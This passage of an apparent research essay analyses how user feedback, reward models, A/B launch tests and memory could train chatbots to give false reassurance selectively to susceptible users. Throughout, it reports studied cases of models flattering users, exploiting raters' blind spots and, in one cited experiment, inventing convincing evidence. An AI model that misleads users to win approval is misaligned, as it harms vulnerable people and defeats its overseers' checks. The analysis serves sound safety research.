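In the formula for pooled ratings, a cue mattered because it raised q(x), the share of gameable people among those whose conversations read like x. If a developer assigns conversations to raters at random, the share of gullible raters doesn't depend on what the user wrote. With the approval rates from the worked example and 2% gullible raters, candour gets more approval than false reassurance in both café conversations, and the first owner's remark about negative people makes no difference.

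But this covers only differences between raters. The raters all read the conversation, and they may agree that different users need different replies. That agreement would appear in T(x, y), the part of a reward model's score that depends on how the conversation and the reply combine. Raters' comparisons may reveal T(x, y) more clearly than hearts do, because both replies in a comparison answer the same message, so A(x) cancels out.

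### Raters who wrote the conversation themselves

Williams and colleagues make one exception to their argument, for annotators who chat with the model themselves. These annotators' messages can reveal what sort of people they are, and the model can learn what such people reward. Their example is the 2022 work by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic that produced HH-RLHF, the dataset Williams and colleagues used as safety data. In data like these, q(x) can vary with the text again.

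A crowdworker who asks about a café for pay probably doesn't own one, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes the HH-RLHF workers as playing the part of a user and judging replies as if they had written the requests. If so, the text would reveal less about the workers. Voters on Chatbot Arena are unpaid but closer to real users. They type their own questions on a public website, read replies from two models and vote for the better one.

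Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta measured how far each group rewards agreement. They added a third dataset, Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries chose among four replies. Where the user had made a claim, a language model graded how agreeable each reply was, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's labels for whether agreement was inappropriate matched human labels in about 92% of test cases.

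| Dataset | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When one reply was more agreeable than the other, people preferred it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The preference was often justified because the user's claim was valid. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the more agreeable reply won more often than it lost by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment. This is consistent with people rewarding agreement more when the dispute is their own, but the datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions.

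The result most relevant to targeting is that the preference for validating replies was generally stronger when the user seemed less open to disagreement, though not uniformly across the datasets. The first café owner's complaint about negative people suggests low openness, and the second owner's "tell me what I'm missing" suggests high openness. So these data do seem to contain a signal that varies with the user.

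The preferences Bhattacharjee and colleagues collected are weak evidence that raters reward exploitation. Users who seemed closed to disagreement may have made different claims from the others, and the more agreeable replies may also have been better written. The researchers did not train a model on these preferences, so their results don't show what a reward model would learn from them.

Finished models do show this kind of difference. The same researchers sent test messages to 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that signalled low openness and 14.0% of those that signalled high openness. The messages also differed in other ways, and the grader considered openness when judging whether agreement was appropriate, so part of the gap may come from the way it was measured. The test also does not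 show which stage of training produced the difference.

### Gentler wording or different facts

Raters who didn't write the conversation can still see the user's cues, and may prefer softer replies for some users. For the first café owner, a rater might choose a reply that acknowledges his work before explaining that the café would lose money. For the second, the same rater might choose one that starts with the figures. Preferring a softer reply for the first owner is not exploitation in itself, because both owners would learn the same fact.

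A chatbot adapts to a user when it changes the tone, order or amount of detail but still leaves the user with an accurate understanding. It exploits a user when, to win approval, it changes what the user will believe. Some replies are hard to classify. For example, a gentle reply that leaves out the expected loss may look like tact, but the owner would still believe the café could be profitable.

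Raters' comparisons can confuse the two. Suppose raters give a reply 1 point for candour, and they also give points for gentleness, 1.5 in the first owner's conversation and 0.2 in the second's. (These values are invented.) They see only two replies, one blunt and candid, the other gentle and false. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the false reply wins with probability

σ(1.5 − 1) ≈ 62% in his conversation, and σ(0.2 − 1) ≈ 31% in hers.

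The data then look as if raters want the chatbot to mislead him but not her, even though they valued candour equally in both conversations. A reply that was both gentle and candid would have scored 2.5 points in his conversation, more than either alternative. If the developer includes such replies in the comparisons, the reward model can learn separately how much raters value tone and candour.

### When raters can't see the error

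That remedy works only if raters notice which replies are false. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined how reliably raters do this. They used GPT-4 to compare the replies in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a statistical model to predict from those features which reply the crowdworkers had preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also improved a reply's chances of being preferred, and no single feature changed those chances by more than about six percentage points.

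The researchers then tested the preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model trained on comparisons) used to train Claude 2. It had learned helpfulness from human judgements and harmlessness from AI judgements. The test used 266 common misconceptions, each stated by a user who asked for comment. A persuasive reply that agreed with the user scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

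Crowdworkers also chose the correction with an explanation less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access. They were not the users who held the false belief, so when they picked the false reply, it had probably won them over by persuading them rather than by appealing to a belief they already held. The researchers had also made the false replies unusually persuasive by using a preference model to select each one from 4,096 attempts.

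One part of the study is close to the cue-swap test from the previous section. Sharma and colleagues had the Claude 2 preference model choose the best of up to 32 sampled replies. They then repeated this with an exchange added to the start of the conversation, in the preference model's input only. In that exchange, the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The replies chosen this way were consistently less sycophantic.

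Since the candidates were the same, only T(x, y) can explain the change. This preference model's scores therefore depended on whether the user asked for honesty. Of the two café owners, only the second would benefit from that. But an explicit request is an obvious cue, and the result doesn't show that the preference model would respond to subtler ones, such as signs that the user depends on the chatbot.

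Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when training exploits raters' mistakes. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. They trained the question-answering model with either a reward model made for the task or one based on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, which imitated how hurried evaluators check code. Afterwards, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

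| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | Evaluators who made more errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. The question-answering model had learned to invent convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. It had no information about individual evaluators, and most of them did worse, which fits the argument that a model can learn only what works on raters in general.

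Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that the training program had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models had not received the passages at all. On those questions, the model could not work out the correct answer and the reward model could not check it, so training could reward only persuasion. (Micah Carroll also co-led the targeting experiment with Williams.)

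Chandna and colleagues repeated the version that used Chatbot Arena votes, with full passages, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or correct the other two versions. The newer model did not become less accurate as its reward rose, even with the shortened passages, so the original result seems to depend on details of the set-up.

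A reward model trained on paid raters' judgments should therefore penalize false claims mainly when the raters could check them. A rater can see from the first café owner's figures that the café would lose money. But if a user asks whether her sister is manipulating her, the rater has only the user's account to go on, and a reply that wrongly confirms her suspicion may look perceptive to every rater. Relationship conversations, where the Claude.ai study found the most potential for harm, contain many claims that raters can't check.

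Raters' preferences may also contribute less to general sycophancy than researchers once assumed. Shapira and colleagues note that most evidence that RLHF increases sycophancy is observational. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sycophancy tests. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. However, these tests average over many prompts, and the therapy-talk experiment showed that such averages can miss a model that misleads 2% of users.

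### A recent preference model at Anthropic

In their Claude.ai study, Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, such as ones where the user wanted the chatbot to confirm a belief or make a personal decision for them. The researchers kept the 360 that most often drew such replies from a smaller model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model picked the best reply from increasingly large sets of them.

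The share of disempowering replies neither fell nor rose substantially as the preference model had more replies to choose from. It would have fallen if the model had tended to score such replies below the alternatives. In some conversations, therefore, the model scored a disempowering reply above alternatives that were not disempowering, but it did not strongly favour such replies overall. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had appeared more favourable to them.

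The test varied how many replies the preference model could choose from, but not what the user revealed, so its overall result could hide targeting of susceptible users. If the preference model raised the share of disempowering replies from 50% to 70% in half the conversations and lowered it to 30% in the other half, the average would stay at 50%. A first check would be to compare conversations in which users seemed dependent on Claude with the rest, though the two groups would differ in other ways too.

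Disempowering replies also need not be false. A direct answer to a question about the user's values could count as one, and the grader sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference. But if the preference model penalizes misleading replies as little as disempowering ones, it would do little to counter users' reactions. Even a small weight on those reactions could then reward the chatbot for misleading a gameable user.

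### AI graders and written principles

AI graders have taken over part of the raters' work, but public documents don't show that they have replaced raters. Anthropic used AI judgements of harmlessness for Claude 2 in 2023. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues wrote that developers now often train on synthetic data generated from written specifications or constitutions, but that human feedback "continues to play a central role". Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 still lists preference selection among paid workers' tasks. None of these sources gives the shares of the reward that come from people and from AI graders.

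An AI grader can score every reply with the same model and the same instructions, so a chatbot has no differences between graders to exploit. But its blind spots are also the same every time, which makes them easier to learn. The judge in the booking experiment, for example, repeatedly missed how the policy avoided admitting an error.

Written principles can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

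The researchers then trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on an AI grader's scores, in separate runs for each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the grader emphasised a value, 36.9% when it emphasised the opposite and 37.9% when it was neutral. The difference went the same way for all 20 values. But the researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to favour sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant principle can reward agreement, but it doesn't measure how often developers' own principles do so.

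A grader told to validate users' views would favour different replies for users with different opinions, but it would teach the chatbot to be equally sycophantic to all of them. The chatbot would learn to target susceptible users only if the grader became more tolerant of falsehoods when a user seemed dependent or fragile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not vary signs of dependence or fragility when they tested the grader.

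A grader could also become stricter when it sees signs of dependence, if its principles include protecting such users. A human rater might do the same. In the earlier example with g = d = 0.6, false reassurance increased the total reward only if users' reactions had more than half of the total weight. If the grader doubles the penalty d for a user who seems dependent, that threshold rises to two-thirds. If sympathy for the user reduces the penalty to 0.2, the threshold falls to a quarter.

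A developer could run the cue-swap test on its AI graders and rater reward models to find out which of these happens. A weight on users' reactions that is safe with one grader could reward a chatbot for targeting susceptible users when used with another.

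## What periodic retraining and A/B tests pass on

Each time a developer updates a chatbot, it can change the weight it gives users' reactions. Users' ratings also influence whether it launches the updated model. The developer deploys a model, collects ratings for a while, and trains several candidate models partly on those ratings. It then compares the best candidates in an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen users and measures how they react. It launches the candidate it prefers and collects the next batch of ratings from that model's conversations.

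### A slower loop than in the laboratory

Williams and colleagues gave their policy fresh ratings in every round, but ChatGPT changes more slowly. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. Each of Han and colleagues' training runs at Meta took only one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips, so collecting reactions and testing candidates probably take up most of a cycle.

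Ratings also go out of date between updates. An update might teach the chatbot a new way to reassure people falsely, such as praising a plan's vision and leaving out the expected loss. In the laboratory, simulated users rated new behavior in the next round. Real users can rate it widely only after launch, and their ratings affect the model only at the next update. Until then, the reward model predicts their reaction from ratings of an older version that seldom behaved this way. The delay slows any drift from mildly indulgent replies to harmful ones, but it also delays the correction if users dislike them.

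However, a slow round can contain much more data. Each laboratory round supplied 20 labelled conversations per environment, while Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million examples.

Training for deployed chatbots also includes more rewards that can counteract user feedback than the laboratory training did, where the user's rating was almost the only reward. OpenAI checks each candidate model before launch with fixed test prompts, safety tests and trials by its own experts. In April 2025, the other rewards and these checks failed to prevent the launch of a sycophantic model.

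### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It combined several changes, including a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, better use of memory, and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A new user-reaction score raises w in the inequality from the first section and leaves less weight for everything else. OpenAI has not published the weights.

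*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose this version. The New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers created many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. In A/B tests of these, users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

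The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process that could have measured this. It launched HH because users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

Complaints began at once. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

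Both of OpenAI's posts describe a general shift towards flattery and agreement. Neither compares kinds of user, so they don't show whether HH flattered some people more than others. One anecdote suggests that it flattered even people who didn't want it. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". A chatbot that misled only gameable users probably wouldn't have encouraged someone who was making fun of it.

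Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases aren't evidence of targeting either, because a chatbot that validates all users equally can still do the most harm to those prone to delusions.

The backlash that ended the update depended on the flattery being so widespread. It reached OpenAI's most vocal users, who hated it and said so publicly within two days. A chatbot that had learned to target its flattery would have been candid with those users and flattered people who liked it, so it would probably have drawn far fewer complaints.

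### User feedback after GPT-4o

The thumbs reward was new in April 2025, but GPT-4o had already learned from users' preferences. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article quoted in a note by ziyunli, reports that ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained the model on which ones people preferred. Prerelease versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the method for later updates because users liked the results, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

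A(x) cancels out of such comparisons, so they are better suited to teaching targeting than scattered thumbs ratings are. As an invented example, suppose users answer 200,000 comparisons a day, 2% of them from gameable users, and in 1% of comparisons exactly one of the two replies is misleading. That gives 40 informative comparisons a day from gameable users. If a cue identified these users perfectly, about 780 informative comparisons would usually be enough to detect that they choose the misleading reply 55% of the time rather than 50%. Collecting that many would take about 20 days, well within a ten-week cycle.

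After the withdrawal, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI says it cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds. Because that figure is an average, it could hide the targeting of susceptible users, as the test scores did in the laboratory.

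Commercial pressure continued to favour what users liked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman's later "code red" memo called for "better use of user signals", according to the Journal, as cited in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 it had considered feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Users of these models can choose a friendlier style, so the chatbot doesn't have to infer who wants one.

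OpenAI also uses feedback to test models. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (May 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. This test covers errors that users noticed and disliked. A gameable user who welcomes false reassurance has no reason to flag it, so the test would miss the replies most relevant to whether a model targets susceptible users.

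Updates may now come more often. An OpenAI document from August 2026 lists May and June updates to GPT-5.5 Instant. On 29 October the company updated the GPT-6 model behind ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans to reduce "excessively flattering language", according to *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* in Tom's Guide. None of these accounts says how much weight users' reactions now have in training, or whether OpenAI compares launch candidates separately for different kinds of user.

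### What an average can select

Training scores each reply separately, so a model can learn to give a particular kind of reply when a particular cue appears. A launch decision based on aggregate metrics depends on each model's overall averages, so two candidates with the same averages look equally good, even if one achieves its approval rate by misleading a few people.

Meta's trial shows how little a small group can change an average. The baseline version got about 1,000 hearts per million prompts. If gameable users send 2% of prompts and react as often as others, they contribute about 20 of these. Now suppose a candidate doubles their hearts by misleading them and treats everyone else as before. Its total rises to 1,020. The standard error of the difference between two such totals, which measures how much they typically differ by chance, is

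√(1,000 + 1,020) ≈ 45.

The gain of 20 is less than half of that. A developer who launched whichever version got more hearts would choose the targeting version about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were equally popular. A cheerful tone that raised hearts by 10% among all users would add 100, and the developer would choose that version more than 98% of the time. With so few reactions, A/B tests mostly favour habits that please many people slightly.

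A larger test, with about 40 million prompts per version, would have an 80% chance of detecting a significant gain from the targeting candidate. The developer would see a 2% rise in hearts, which looks like an improvement, but the test wouldn't show what caused the rise.

Splitting the results by kind of user would help more. Among gameable users alone, the original test would show 40 hearts against 20. The standard error of that difference is √60 ≈ 7.7, so the difference is 2.6 standard errors and probably not due to chance. But the developer would need a way to identify these users. If its classifier flagged 5% of prompts, including all those from gameable users, the test would show 70 hearts against 50, a difference of only 1.8 standard errors. A developer who checked a hundred groups would also expect about five false alarms at the usual 5% level. Even a real difference would show only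 that the group liked the new version more, so someone would have to read the replies to find out why.

Han and colleagues suggest using their reward model to block new versions that it predicts would earn fewer hearts, alongside checks for helpfulness, factuality and safety. The reward model check uses an average predicted score, so, like the total number of hearts, it can miss changes that affect only a small group of users.

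Usage metrics are more sensitive than hearts because they record an outcome for every user, who either comes back or doesn't. Suppose, again with invented rates, that half of all users return on a given day and that misleading gameable users raises their rate from 50% to 70%. If 2% of users are gameable, the overall rate rises by 0.4 percentage points. With a million users per version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07 points, so a test would clearly detect the gain, which is nearly six times as large. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so OpenAI could run a test of that size on a small fraction of them. Daily return was one of the measures on which HH did best.

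Launch decisions are much more likely to preserve targeting than to create it, because they can favour targeting only if training has already produced a candidate that does it. Choosing one of five candidates provides at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information, far too little to determine which cues should lead to which replies. By contrast, Han and colleagues' training run had about 10,000 steps with 128 examples each.

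### How a small habit could grow over several updates

Small changes accumulate if each update starts from the previous model. In the earlier example based on Shapira and colleagues' formula, a single training run with k = 20 made the chatbot give plainly gameable users false reassurance more often than softened criticism. Four updates, each a quarter as strong (k = 5), have the same total effect. The table uses the same invented rewards.

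| Updates so far | Softened criticism, all users | False reassurance, plainly gameable users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 32% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 34% | 13% |
| 3 | 37% | 64% |
| 4 | 39% | 96% |

A review after the first update would find little wrong, because the chatbot would still be candid with plainly gameable users almost 99% of the time. Most of the increase in misleading answers to these users comes in the second and third updates. These figures assume the rewards stay the same and the reward model identifies gameable users without error.

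Something similar may have happened with general flattery in GPT-4o. After the withdrawal, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. These included GG, the March version that OpenAI had just restored. An A/B test can miss this kind of drift because it compares the new version with the current one, which may already have drifted. OpenAI was also reluctant to go back further than GG because it would have lost that version's gains in maths, science and coding. An unwanted behaviour can survive if the same model also has improvements that the developer wants to keep.

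Starting each update from a pretrained base model, instead of from the previous update, would limit this accumulation. OpenAI says it post-trains ChatGPT models this way, which would mean that an update doesn't directly inherit the last one's behavior. With the same base model and rewards each time, false reassurance would then stay at 1.2% instead of growing.

The old chatbot's habits could still pass to the new model in other ways. OpenAI fine-tunes models partly on replies written by existing models, and the new reward model may learn from ratings of the old chatbot. At 1.2%, false reassurance is twelve times as common as before the first update. The next reward model therefore has more ratings of it and can estimate its popularity with gameable users more accurately.

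### When the chatbot changes its users

A chatbot can also affect who keeps using it and what they come to expect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied this problem in systems that recommend news in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change that a learning system causes in its own future data. Besides learning to predict clicks better, a recommender can improve its accuracy by driving away readers who are hard to predict or by making readers' interests more predictable.

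Programs trained in the ordinary way often ignore such opportunities. In one of the researchers' tests, a program repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by half a point but raised its reward in the next round by a full point. Trained only on its immediate reward, the program learned to defect, as intended. The incentive to cooperate was hidden, meaning that it existed but the program didn't respond to it.

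The researchers then added population-based training, a method that runs many programs in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their training settings. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each was still trained only on its immediate reward. The selection step favoured programs whose earlier choices had put them in a better position.

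Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news recommender. Showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made readers' interests shift faster and further and sped up changes in the mix of readers. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader typically dominated. They had built both kinds of shift into the simulation, so the results show how selection can speed up these shifts but don't measure how large they are in real products.

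Launch decisions resemble this selection step if they depend on how often users return. Training on rewards for single replies doesn't directly reward a chatbot for making a user more dependent on it, but choosing the version with the highest daily return rate in an A/B test does, if the test runs long enough for the dependence to develop. The resemblance is limited, since a company chooses among a handful of candidates a few times a year, whereas population-based training copied and compared 20 recommenders every ten steps.

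Changes in the user base could make targeting easier to learn. Suppose, again with invented rates, that 90% of gameable users but only 80% of others stay from one update to the next. With no new users, the share of gameable users would rise from 2% to about 6% after ten updates. In the worked example, a cue would then have to be only about 12 times as common among gameable users as among others, down from 39 times, for false reassurance to earn better feedback overall.

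New users would dilute this effect. ChatGPT grew from about 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to about 800 million that autumn, and if 2% of the new users are gameable, their arrival moves the overall gameable share back towards 2%. Growth does less to offset changes in existing users. Someone who has relied on a chatbot's reassurance for months may come to expect it and give candid replies a thumbs-down. Cheng and colleagues found that people wanted to return to a sycophantic chatbot, but they didn't follow participants for long enough to see whether they began to rate candid replies lower.

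Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which regularly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment so that it can't benefit from its own earlier influence. It worked well in their simple tests but not in the news simulation. In an A/B test, the equivalent would be rotating users among candidates, so that no candidate gets all the credit for users it has made dependent. But the developer could then no longer measure a candidate's effects on people over several weeks, and some harms take that long to appear.

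The developer could check more directly by keeping old versions of the chatbot and giving each version the same stored conversations. If successive versions gave more false reassurance in conversations from users who had rewarded it, but not in conversations from other users, that would be evidence that targeting was growing. The check doesn't depend on users' complaints, and the developer could run it before launching each new version.

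## How memory changes the signal

A chatbot's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed between updates, but the text it receives about each user can keep growing. Many assistants now carry information from one chat to the next, so a remark the first café owner made in March could still affect the answers he gets in June. This memory can change learning in three ways. It can provide a clearer cue that training can connect with his ratings. It can let a habit the chatbot has already learned take effect from his first message. And it can let the chatbot adjust to his past reactions without any training.

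### How past chats reach the model

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. An older version keeps a list of separate facts, while a newer one continually updates a broader summary. Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* reports that the version released to paying US users starting in June 2026 uses their chat history to update memories in the background. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use.

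*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a memory system usually extracts facts and preferences from old chats, retrieves those that seem related to a new message, and inserts them into the model's input. Some assistants may skip the retrieval. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites instructions that people have extracted from commercial chatbots, which suggest that the chatbots usually receive a fixed set of memories at the start of each chat.

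With memory, the text x has two parts, the memory text m and the current chat c. The policy's probability of giving reply y becomes π(y | m, c), so a cue in m can change the reply even if c contains none.

### A clearer cue

Memory can strengthen a cue by showing that it recurs. Suppose, for illustration, that gameable users complain about negative people in 20% of their chats and other users in 5%. In a single chat, the complaint is only 4 times as common among gameable users, far short of the 39 times that the worked example required. But if chats are independent, 12% of gameable users complain in at least four out of ten chats, compared with 0.1% of other users, which makes this pattern nearly 120 times as common among gameable users.

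A summary that records frequent complaints of this kind would therefore be a strong cue. A record of only whether the user had ever complained would be a weaker cue than a single chat, because after ten chats 89% of gameable users and 40% of the others would have complained at least once. The figure of 120 is too high for real users, since some people who aren't gameable complain constantly.

A model writes these summaries, so it may describe the same habit in similar words for many users. That consistent wording would be easier to learn from than the users' own varied phrasing, and the data would more closely resemble the profiles Claude wrote for the laboratory experiment.

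Summaries can also lose the cue that a user is susceptible. OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory on whether it carries useful context forward, follows preferences and constraints, and stays current. "Prefers encouragement to criticism" could count as a preference, but a tendency to believe whatever the chatbot says probably wouldn't. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) tested three commercial memory systems. One, Mem0, kept an average of 1.3 memories per conversation on moral questions, or about 47 tokens.

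### Whether training includes the memory

A clearer cue can affect training only if the developer keeps the memory text with the rating. OpenAI's memory page says the company may use chats and "remembered information" to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* and *Your Year with ChatGPT* have similar terms. Memories may therefore enter training in some form, but none of these sources establishes that they are kept with ratings.

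OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around a rating, but its policy is unclear about whether that includes memory text the user never typed in that conversation. Anthropic keeps any "custom styles or conversation preferences" with a rated conversation and leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, but it doesn't list memory as either kept or excluded. If Anthropic did keep a memory summary with the rating, it would also keep information from the user's other chats.

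Public documents also leave open whether reward models at either company receive memory text. The inputs that Han and colleagues list for Meta's reward model include up to ten turns of chat but no memory. What training can teach depends on which models receive the text:

- If both the reward model and the policy receive m during training, the reward can favour different replies for different profiles, and the policy can learn to give them.
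- If only the policy receives m, the reward model averages over users with different profiles. The policy has a cue, but the score gives it no reason to use it.
- If only the reward model receives m, the scores vary with the profile, but the policy can't tell which profile it is answering.

Deleting memory text from the training data makes targeting harder to learn, but it also pushes the chatbot towards sycophancy with everyone. In live chats, memory may already have made the chatbot more likely to reassure people who want reassurance. Suppose it gives false reassurance to gameable users ten times as often as to others. With the approval rates from the worked example and 2% gameable users, 17% of the ratings for false reassurance come from gameable users, and its average approval rises from 21% to 32%. Without the memory text, the reward model's training data show only that false reassurance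 has become more popular. The ratio would have to reach about 64 before false reassurance earned as much approval as candour, but the reward would then favour it for everyone.

Williams and colleagues suggest that users could, even by accident, train a model through their feedback to behave harmfully only when it sees their own profile, for example in its memory. That requires both the policy and the reward to depend on the profile. One person's ratings would also have little effect among millions, so training is more likely to teach the model to respond to a kind of profile that many users share.

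### Habits that act from the first message

Without notes, the laboratory policy sometimes needed a second turn to tell users apart. Memory can remove that delay. If the first café owner's profile already contains the cue, a chatbot that has learned to respond to it can mislead him in its first reply.

No public study has tested how memory affects a habit that a chatbot learned from real users' ratings. The available evidence is about how existing models react to stored text. After withdrawing the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. It gave no figures, so memory could have worsened sycophancy toward certain kinds of users, or these cases could have been occasional mistakes unrelated to the kind of user.

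Xiang and colleagues asked models factual questions with and without a short memory that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a user's recollection from school that the Great Wall is visible from space. Adding the memory cut the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 56.1% to 40.2% and raised its rate of sycophantic answers from 24.3% to 52.3%.

Bensal and colleagues simulated users who expressed a misconception in one chat, then asked a model a related question. They measured how often the model switched to the answer the misconception favoured, counting only questions it had answered correctly without context. The table gives their results for GPT-5.2.

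| What the model received from the earlier chat | Moral questions | Science and medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| The full chat | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Memories from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Memories from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

A short memory can mislead a model more than the conversation it came from, because the extracted memory can omit the assistant's side of the argument. With Mem0, the rates on moral questions were similar whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). With Zep, challenging it reduced the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%.

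Pulipaka and colleagues gave each of 18 models a set of stored memories, then tested it on single questions that called for a neutral answer. The median model failed on 97.8% of the sycophancy items, and GPT-5.2, the best, failed on 59%. Disabling memory lowered the rates substantially. But the researchers had searched for memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted an item as failed if any one of three replies was sycophantic. GPT-5.2's 59% could mean that as few as 26% of its individual replies were sycophantic. These figures help compare models on hard cases, but they don't measure how often memory misleads users in ordinary chats.

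A model that simply agreed with whatever it found in memory would do the same, so none of this is learned targeting. But it could make targeting easier to reinforce. If a profile raises the rate of false reassurance from one reply in a thousand to one in a hundred, the behaviour initially grows about ten times faster under the formula for weak optimisation. A profile that describes someone as gullible might have the opposite effect, since Williams and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models more careful with such users.

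### Does memory affect some users more than others?

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used two weeks of real chats from 38 American students, who each sent about 90 everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

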